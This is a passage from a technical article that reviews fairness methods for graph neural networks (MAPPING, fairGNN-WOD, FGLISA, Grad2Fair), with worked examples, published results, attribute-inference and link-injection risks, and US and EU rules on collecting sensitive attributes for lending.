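The card and car example, where both EDITS measures were zero, shows the advantage over EDITS. In that example, pairs A (neither item) and B (both items) were in group 0, and pairs C and D (one item each) were in group 1.

| Pairs compared | Feature distance | Centred | Distance in S | Centred | Product |
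|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pair with itself | 0 | −0.854 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.427 |
| Two pairs in the same group | 1.414 | 0.561 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.280 |
| Two pairs in different groups | 1 | 0.146 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.073 |

Each pair has one comparison with itself, one within its group and two with the other group. The average product is (0.427 − 0.280 + 0.073 + 0.073) / 4, or 0.073. Distance correlation, the version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.28. The card column alone gives exactly zero, as does the car column alone.

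### How MAPPING cleans a graph

MAPPING first deletes S and any feature whose distance correlation with S is above 0.7. It also drops features that are both among the 20% most related to S and among the 20% least related to the task label. This step tests each feature separately, so it would leave the card and the car in place.

The second step gives each remaining feature a weight, chosen to minimise

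L_r + λ₁·‖W‖₁ + λ₂·V²(X̂, S) − λ₃·L_a.

L_r is the distance between the original features and the reweighted ones (X̂), W holds the weights, and L_a is the error of an adversary that predicts S from X̂. Here V² covers all the features jointly, so lowering it can push either the card's weight or the car's towards zero. But V² also depends on scale, so small weights can lower it without hiding anything, as with EDITS, and only the L_r term discourages this.

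To clean the links, MAPPING trains a one-layer GCN to predict the task labels and learns a weight for each existing link. It then deletes links whose weight falls below a threshold (0.65 on German) and adds no new ones. The training objective penalizes V²(Ŷ, S), the distance covariance between the predictions and S. This step therefore aims to make the predictions independent of S, but it doesn't directly require the remaining links to hide S.

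Unlike EDITS, MAPPING uses the task labels, both to choose features and to weight links. The table lists each method's accuracy in per cent, followed by ΔDP and ΔEO in percentage points, all averaged over ten runs with a GCN.

| Graph | Plain GCN | EDITS | MAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 72.0 / 31.4 / 22.6 | 69.8 / 4.9 / 4.9 | 70.8 / 4.5 / 4.0 |
| Bail | 87.5 / 9.3 / 8.2 | 84.8 / 7.2 / 4.4 | 88.9 / 2.8 / 0.7 |
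| Credit | 76.2 / 9.0 / 6.1 | 75.2 / 5.3 / 3.6 | 76.7 / 1.4 / 0.2 |

Both gaps also fell with GraphSAGE and GIN on all three graphs. Accuracy fell by at most 4.9 points, with GIN on Bail. The best result in the table is for Bail, because accuracy rose slightly and was far above the 62% that a constant prediction would achieve. On German, the accuracy of 70.8% is barely better than approving everyone would achieve.

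Distance covariance also extends easily to several sensitive attributes. When Song and Palanisamy cleaned the German dataset for gender and age together, a GCN's ΔDP fell from 36.2 to 9.3 points for gender and from 28.6 to 4.9 for age.

### What the attacker could still learn

The attacker in *MAPPING* has the cleaned features, the cleaned links and everyone's task label. The attacker also knows the true group of 0.3% to 20% of the people, and trains a one-layer GCN on them to predict everyone else's group, but can't query or alter the lender's model. Song and Palanisamy have in mind a company that posts data for a public competition, or a department that passes processed records to another.

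The MAPPING paper plots the attacker's accuracy on the German dataset before and after cleaning but doesn't give exact figures. It reports that cleaning only the links hardly changed the attacker's accuracy, partly because MAPPING deleted few links on this graph. Cleaning the features accounted for most of the drop, and cleaning both lowered accuracy slightly further. The fairness results on German follow the same pattern. A GCN's ΔDP was 4.5 points with the full method, 5.9 without the link steps, and 25.7 without the feature steps.

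The paper's figure of about 10% for the fall in attack accuracy comes from comparing artificial networks generated with and without bias, so it doesn't measure MAPPING's effect. Those networks had groups of 500 and 2,000 people for one attribute and 700 and 1,800 for the other, so always guessing the larger group would be right 80% and 72% of the time. In the German dataset, about 69% of people are men, so an attack with 69% accuracy could be doing no better than always guessing that someone is a man. Balanced accuracy would avoid this problem.

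The attacker is also weak. Song and Palanisamy left out non-linear functions in their artificial experiments and kept the same attack set-up for German. A linear attacker trained in the usual way on the card and car data would give everyone a probability of 0.5, even though the two columns together fully determine S. Their test can therefore show only that a simple attack became harder. They also ran the attack only on German, not on Bail, where the cleaned data was most useful.

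### Cleaning requires the attribute it hides

FairDrop, EDITS, MAPPING and Graphair all need S before they can hide it, but many organisations have it for only some people, or for nobody.

*Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 14% of teenage Facebook users had fully public profiles. If a random 14% of a network disclosed their group, FairDrop could classify only about 2% of the links, because it needs to know the group of the person at each end. Disclosure is also rarely random. For example, women applying for software jobs may withhold their gender because they expect discrimination, which leaves the known cases mostly male.

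Missing groups can be guessed from other data, but even a decent guess can hide the gap it should reveal. In the loan example, district gives the right group for four of the six people, all except persons 3 and 6. The lender who uses averaged incomes approves persons 1 to 4, which includes two of the three people in district B (persons 3 and 4) and two of the three outside it (persons 1 and 2). Both districts have an approval rate of two-thirds, so the estimated ΔDP is zero, while the true ΔDP is 67 points.

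If errors in the guessed attribute are unrelated to the decisions, the damage is milder. With two equal groups and a guess that is right 80% of the time in each, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. But guesses and decisions usually draw on the same features and links, so errors in the guess are probably related to the decisions.

### fairGNN-WOD: inferring groups without any demographic data

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, train a model without recorded groups. The method fits a variational autoencoder, a network that learns hidden variables from which it can rebuild the data. It treats one of these variables as the sensitive attribute, S. This variable has two values and must help explain both the features and the links.

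A penalty keeps the hidden variables from correlating with the task labels. Without it, the model might put successful applicants in one group and unsuccessful ones in the other. But if the true groups have different base rates, S does correlate with the labels, and the penalty pushes the inferred groups away from the true ones.

The second stage freezes these guesses and trains a GNN without changing the data. It splits each person's vector into several parts, finds the part that best predicts the inferred group, and masks some of it. It also penalises the covariance between the inferred group and the predictions. The aim is to keep useful information that correlates with S, such as which school someone attended.

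The first stage doesn't specify which attribute to infer, so the hidden variable could represent age, gender or a shared hobby. This is less of a problem on the test graphs than it would often be, because nearly all links stay within a region on Pokec and within an age group on Credit. A variable that explains the links well is therefore likely to resemble the attribute the test uses. Bail would be a harder test because its links are almost unrelated to race, but the paper doesn't include it. The paper also doesn't report how often the inferred groups were right.

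### FGLISA: learning from a few known groups

FGLISA, the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, starts from a small set of people whose groups are known. It also uses a variational autoencoder, but with two sets of hidden variables, one for information related to S and one for everything else. The known cases tie the first set to the intended attribute, which fairGNN-WOD can't do. A penalty keeps the two sets independent so that race, for example, doesn't distort a guess about gender.

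FGLISA then trains its predictions to relate equally to both inferred groups. It fixes the guesses about group membership before applying the fairness penalty, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by moving people between groups. In the loan example, swapping persons 3 and 6 would reduce the gap from 67 points to zero. Like fairGNN-WOD, FGLISA changes the training but not the graph.

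The method assumes that S has no direct effect on the task label. This assumption fails if past lenders refused people because of their group, which is one of the cases where a fairness method matters most.

The table shows the published results for both methods. Each cell gives accuracy, ΔDP and ΔEO.

| Method | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 78.1 / 11.7 / 9.6 | 69.9 / 7.5 / 6.2 | 68.9 / 8.4 / 7.8 |
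| fairGNN-WOD | 75.4 / 3.6 / 2.7 | 70.3 / 2.8 / 2.9 | 69.1 / 2.8 / 3.8 |
| FGLISA | 75.8 / 5.8 / 4.7 | 69.5 / 2.7 / 2.8 | 67.3 / 1.6 / 2.5 |

The two papers report identical GCN scores, but *fairGNN-WOD* labels the first figure for each Pokec graph as AUC, while the FGLISA paper labels it as accuracy. At least one label is wrong, so the small differences in that column mean little.

Both methods cut ΔDP by half or more on every graph, but on Credit both were less accurate than always predicting the more common label (77.9%). FGLISA also had a larger ΔDP there than fairGNN-WOD, even though it was given some people's groups. That information should help, so differences in tuning may matter more than the extra data. Wang and colleagues don't state in the article how many people's groups FGLISA was given, so the value of that information is hard to judge.

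The first stage of both methods is itself an attribute-inference attack, and the better it works, the more clearly it shows that the data reveals S. It also leaves the organisation with a file of guessed races or genders that nobody agreed to provide. Since neither method cleans the graph, someone who obtained the data could run the same attack.

### Grad2Fair: reweighting the mistakes

Grad2Fair, a method by Zhu and colleagues, uses gradients instead of guessing each person's group. Here, a gradient measures how strongly a small change in a person's features would change the model's error on that person. In seven artificial networks of increasing bias, the difference between the groups' average gradients for misclassified people grew with ΔDP, with a correlation of 0.93.

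Grad2Fair first trains a model normally for 50 or 100 rounds, then continues with only the half of the training nodes about which the model is most confident. This is meant to exaggerate its bias. Next, Grad2Fair measures the size of the gradient for each misclassified person and rescales these sizes to run from 0 to 1. A new model then trains on everyone, with a weight of

1 + λ · (rescaled gradient)

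for each person the first model got wrong and a weight of 1 for everyone else. With λ = 10, three misclassified people with gradients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get weights of 1, 6 and 11. Only the training objective changes.

With a GCN on Credit, ΔDP fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%. The standard deviation of ΔDP was 4.6, almost as large as the average, so some runs were much less fair than others. On Pokec-n, ΔDP fell from 2.8 to 0.9 and accuracy from 68.6% to 67.2%. With GIN on Pokec-z, ΔDP fell from 3.6 to 1.6 and accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%. Grad2Fair takes about as long per round of training as an ordinary GNN, while Fairwos, which first infers the missing groups, took roughly seven times as long on Credit.

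There is stronger evidence that the method works than for the explanation of how it works. On Pokec-z, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely before the bias-exaggerating stage, and that stage increased the difference between their averages only from 0.000024 to 0.000029 with a GCN. For the reported results on Credit and Pokec-n, Zhu and colleagues turned the stage off because predictions were fairer without it. Giving extra weight to hard cases may help the less well-served group even if gradients reveal little about who belongs to it.

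Switching the stage off also required knowing ΔDP, which Zhu and colleagues could calculate because their datasets record S. A lender without S couldn't make that choice. As a substitute for ΔDP, Zhu and colleagues propose GradDist, the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients divided by the full range. Its correlation with the amount of bias was between 0.87 and 0.90 in three families of artificial networks. But the two peaks may not correspond to the two groups, and GradDist handles only attributes with two values.

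Measuring the gap directly requires knowing S only for a sample, which is much easier than getting it for everyone. With 1,000 people from each group and an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error for the gap is about 4.4 points. A sample of this size could detect the gap of a plain GCN on Credit, but it couldn't distinguish a gap of 1 point from a gap of 3. The sample would also have to represent people who prefer not to disclose their group.

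### When the law allows the data

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Lenders may ask as part of a self-test of their own compliance if they tell applicants that answering is optional. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, lenders must ask for ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor them. *fairGNN-WOD* describes a broader rule, under which US lenders must be fair without collecting an applicant's race, religion, nationality or sex.

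Even when lenders may collect these attributes, Regulation B forbids them to consider the attributes in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law allows it. The regulation has no specific provision for cleaning training data. It doesn't forbid lenders to ask about age, the sensitive attribute in the Credit dataset, but it restricts how they may use it.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. A lender relying on this exception couldn't send the original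 graph and its racial labels to an outside firm for cleaning. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider exception that would also cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them.

Special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender, age or region. A company still needs a legal basis under ordinary data-protection law to use gender, age or region, but it doesn't need this exception. Most of the standard test graphs therefore use attributes that are easier to collect lawfully than race.

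### Graphs that change after cleaning

The tests of MAPPING, fairGNN-WOD, FGLISA and Grad2Fair on real data all used fixed graphs. Real networks gain members and links, and a single new member can make the groups' approval rates unequal again. Suppose the lender uses the graph that FairDrop left, with one link and a ΔDP of zero. Person 7, a member of group 1 who earns 30 and is a friend of person 4, becomes a customer. Person 4's averaged income drops from 45 to 40 and person 7's is 30, both below the cut-off of 42. The lender now approves one of four people in group 1 and still two of three in group 0, a gap of 42 points.

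Running FairDrop again would delete the new link, but only if the lender knows person 7's group. MAPPING could reuse its feature weights for new people, but it has no learned weights for their links. Graphair's trained encoder can process new people without S, but its fairness depends on how closely they resemble the people in its training data.

In *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) study what happens to fairness when a model is applied to a graph that differs from its training graph. They show that fairness on the new graph depends partly on how far each group's representations shift from those in the training graph. They propose training on many generated graphs with strong and varied bias, while keeping each group's representations close to those from the original graph. This makes the model less dependent on one network, but the generated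 graphs have to reflect the changes that actually occur.

People may also add links on purpose. In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain and colleagues (2022) found that adding a small number of links could make predictions much less fair with little loss of accuracy. Their attack connected people who differed in both group and label, and FairDrop tends to keep links between groups.

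Counting such links isn't an adequate safeguard, as the loan graph shows. If somebody adds a link between persons 2 and 4 to FairDrop's output graph, person 4's averaged income again falls to 40 and the lender refuses the loan. ΔDP rises from zero to 33 points, while sensitive homophily stays at zero. Running FairDrop again would not remove the new link. Monitoring the lender's decisions would reveal the change if the lender knows S for enough of the people affected.
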